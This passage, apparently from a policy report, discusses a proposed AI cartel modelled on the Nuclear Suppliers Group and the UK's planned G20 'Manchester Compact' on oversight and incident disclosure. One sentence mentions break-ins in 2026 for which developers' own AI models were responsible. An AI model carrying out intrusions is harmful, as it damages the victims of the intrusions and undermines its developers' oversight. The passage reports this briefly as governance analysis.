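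The proposed AI cartel is modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports and impose stricter terms on outsiders. India could not buy sensitive nuclear technology from them until it won an exemption in 2008. An AI cartel could similarly require buyers of its members' military AI to follow its standards. For companies, the precedent is the American chemical industry, which supported a treaty on chemical weapons because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

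Vaynman and Volpe write that the cartel could succeed only if a cheat could not keep its advantage secret for long, the advantage was limited, and the first country to reach AGI could not eliminate its rivals. They also assume that progress will be fairly visible because companies have commercial reasons to publicise it. That assumption looks weaker after the break-ins of 2026, because even the developers were slow to recognise that their own models were responsible. Given these conditions, the cartel would work best when nobody was close to a decisive lead, which is also when states have the least reason to attack.

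Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that some forms of governance might also entrench the leading companies and make it harder for others to enter. Outsiders might then have a stronger reason to build their own developer, which Abecassis and colleagues want them to do.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a broader agreement called the "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which neither the Accord nor the September proposals brought together.

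The Compact is still only a plan. Disclosing incidents promptly could make a government less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, even if the Compact did nothing to slow the race. A limit on the speed of AI development would be more ambitious, and is unlikely while the American president regards AI as a race with no second place. Most G20 members have no frontier developer, so whether the United States and China sign matters more than how many countries do.
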